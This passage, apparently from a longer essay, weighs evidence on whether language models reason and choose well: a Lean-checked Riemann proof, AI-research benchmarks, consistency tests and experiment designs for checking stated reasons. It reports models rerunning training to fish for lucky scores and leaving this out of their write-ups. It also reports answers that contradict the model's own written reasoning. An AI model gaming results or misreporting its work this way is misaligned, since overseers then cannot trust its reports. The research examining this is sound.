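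The result refutes the claim that models can only return memorised answers, because there was no proof to memorise. Claude also could not have copied most of its proof in pieces, because, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the code is probably longer than all the Lean that people have ever written.

Even if Claude recombined known methods, that is not a limit peculiar to models, because mathematicians also build proofs from earlier results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The hard part is choosing which results to combine. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it helps complete the proof. With ten valid continuations at each of 100 steps, there would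 be 10^100 paths, too many to try, so whoever or whatever chose the steps must have favoured promising ones.

Alpöge did some of that choosing. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. This is a fair objection to treating the proof as Claude's unaided work. Alpöge himself says, in a remark McBurnett quotes in *After the heroes* (2026), that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Models also do not always need so much help with new mathematics. Torres reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted the proof with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

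Sceptics could also suspect that AI companies report successes on whichever famous problems suit their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks this was a reasonable question about earlier results. The suspicion is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as the test to watch.

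De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a real proof must give people understanding, which 17 million lines of code do not. They may be right about what mathematicians want from a proof, but a reader's failure to follow an argument is not evidence that whoever produced it lacks ability. That failure does make Boghossian's question harder to answer, because people cannot check whether Claude represented the reason the theorem is true until they know that reason themselves. The proof also does not refute Højer's narrower point, since Lean guaranteed the logic, not anything in Claude's training.

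### Choosing which experiment to run

Finding a proof is theoretical reasoning towards a goal that someone else has set. *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026) reports a colleague's view that AI lacks real creativity because it has never posed a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts, and hardly any mathematicians would pass the test. But deciding what to pursue is a different ability from pursuing it, and researchers have begun to measure part of the ability to decide.

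*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Differences in programming skill therefore could not explain the outcome, and memory could not explain much of it, because Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems from scratch and kept them private.

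They measured efficiency by the computing time needed to reach the same score. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score an expert finished with after 40, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model fairly clearly beat the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

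The model's advantage was in pursuing a goal with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems this could be chance. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored any smaller improvement, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new component, but neither did any of the experts'.

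The research group Epoch AI set a broader task, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

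Both models also reported inflated results. They reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models' transcripts show that they recognised the effect on their scores, so they were not simply ignorant of the statistics. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open whether this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. If it was cheating, the models reasoned competently towards the wrong goal, a high reported score.

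Differences between the two studies help reconcile their results. Epoch AI tested older models on one task and required them to find an idea, build it and judge it. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied a coding agent and quick feedback, and scored the final submissions on data that the models never saw, which made a lucky run less useful. Newer models that had probably read about the human method still did not fully match it, so Epoch AI's task tested execution as well as invention. Together, the results support the claim that models can choose good means to a well-defined end, but there is much less evidence that they can choose the end or judge their own success honestly.

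### Easy questions asked many times

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that need the same skill. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

The five best models were right on 96–98% of single attempts. When they had to get all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, 16 correct answers in all, they succeeded on an average of 85.8% of families. If a model gets c of its six attempts at a question right, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all right is

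C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from c. With five right out of six, this is 5/15, or one-third. A single slip therefore costs a model two-thirds of its score on that question, and multiplying the scores of four questions lowers the result further. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single attempts but consistent on only 63.0% of families.

The models' failures were mostly spread across question families. If a model lacked a skill altogether, its failures would cluster in the families that need it. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score on single questions was 93.8%, so unrelated failures would have given a score of about 0.938^4, or 77.4%, on families of four, close to the actual 80.5%. But not all the failures were random slips. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and models from different companies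 often failed the same one. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and had little trouble with the other three.

Most of these mistakes are weak evidence about reasoning or choice, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. If an assistant miscounts the exits in a photograph and recommends the wrong building, its choice may still have been sensible given what it took the photograph to show. More written reasoning hardly helped with images, but it raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on mathematical and symbolic questions from 55.1% to 97.5%.

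Two smaller groups of mistakes are more damaging to the case for deliberative reasoning. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise, much as sceptics who attribute models' answers to pattern matching would predict. The second group is 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by small models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, so its written reasoning did not determine its answer.

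Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Their exam is therefore good at finding weaknesses, but models fail it more often than they fail everyday questions.

### What standard is fair?

A common reply to such failures is that people make mistakes too. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2024), whose work Millière and Buckner describe, found that models and people make some of the same mistakes. They used tasks such as the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. People do better when the rule is about under-age drinking than when it is about letters and numbers. Models, like people, were more accurate when the content of a problem agreed with its logic, and they were less confident on problems that took people longer.

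People are also swayed by content, so the argument that a system swayed by content cannot reason would show that people cannot reason either. This similarity does not establish that models reason. Two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons, and a model trained on human writing could have learned the mistake from that writing.

The reply also fails where models are worse than people or go wrong in a different way. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared models and people on moral dilemmas. People tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, and the models showed this bias more strongly. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which the human participants did not. Such a model may advise against reporting a colleague when asked "Should I report this?" and against staying silent when asked "Should I keep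 quiet?" Cheung and colleagues traced the biases mainly to the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, so human weakness does not excuse them.

The easy questions also show a mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. Kelly and colleagues' human raters were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, where models were weak. On the final test questions, the raters were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. The selection of questions favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that were hard for models and removed any that fewer than three of four raters solved.

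They also asked each rater only once. If attempts were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would answer correctly 16 times in a row only about 21% of the time. Someone who understands a question will usually answer it correctly again, so the true figure is presumably much higher, but nobody has measured it. A fair test of ability would give people and models the same questions and the same number of attempts.

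Being more consistent than people is not always a good sign either. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares answers to differently worded versions of questions about values. It reports that people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so 100% of the time. A model might do this because it understands that the versions are equivalent or because it has one stock answer to the whole topic.

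Human performance is the wrong standard for deciding whether to rely on a model. A pharmacy needs to keep its error rate below a certain level whether a person or a model fills the prescriptions. And when millions of people consult the same model, its bias pushes them all in the same direction, whereas the errors of many separate advisers would partly cancel out.

### Testing the claim that a model chose B because it was safer

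These distinctions apply to a single choice. Suppose a user asks how to drive home and mentions that ice is forecast on the mountain pass. Route A goes over the pass and takes 40 minutes, and route B follows a valley road and takes 60. The assistant recommends B and writes that it is safer. Because one answer might be luck, researchers run each version of the question 100 times, and the assistant recommends B in 95 of them.

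The researchers first move the ice from the pass to the valley road. If recommendations of B fall to 10, the forecast made the difference. If they stay at 95, safety did not determine the recommendation, whatever reason the assistant gave. Changing the colour of the car should have no effect. The researchers can also vary the size of the risk. An assistant that weighs safety against time should recommend the pass again when the chance of ice is tiny and the valley road takes five hours. If it avoids the pass whenever the message mentions ice, it is following a cruder rule.

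Rewording the case helps show whether the assistant is responding to the danger or to the word "ice". The user could mention rain this afternoon and a temperature of −4°C by evening. If the assistant still recommends B, it has probably worked out that the pass will be slippery. If it also avoids the pass because someone sells ice cream at the top, it is reacting to the word. The researchers should ask both "Should I take the pass?" and "Should I avoid it?", in case the assistant leans towards "no". They also need many wordings. *Measured or Real?* (2026) examines which school science questions models get wrong and finds that the pattern of errors from a single prompt format has a reliability of at most 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over 32 formats raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

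Next they reverse the options and list the valley road first. If recommendations of B drop from 95 to 8, the assistant mostly picks whichever option comes second, which would also explain a failure to react when the ice moved. A drop from 95 to 91 would still be consistent with the safety explanation. Order affects people too. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* covers a political survey question in which reversing the answers changed the share of people choosing one of them by about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for OpenAI's model and 10.6 for Mistral's.

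An assistant could pass all these tests by tracking something that usually accompanies danger, such as the likelihood of delay. To check, the researchers look for network activity that represents danger in unrelated cases, such as ladders and medicines. They alter this activity so that the network represents the pass as safe, while the user's message still mentions ice. If the assistant switches to A, and a random alteration of the same size has no effect, its representation of danger helped to produce the choice. If only the explanation changes, the explanation and the choice have different causes. It would be hardest to interpret no change at all, because the researchers may have found the wrong activity.

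If every test supports the claim, the assistant chose B because it represented B as safer. It might still have favoured safety only because it expected a grader to reward caution, which researchers could test by teaching it that the grader prefers speed. A mixed result is more likely than a clean one, and researchers would then replace the original claim with a more exact one. In the figures above, moving the ice changed the assistant's recommendation in 85 of 100 runs, and reordering the options changed it in four.
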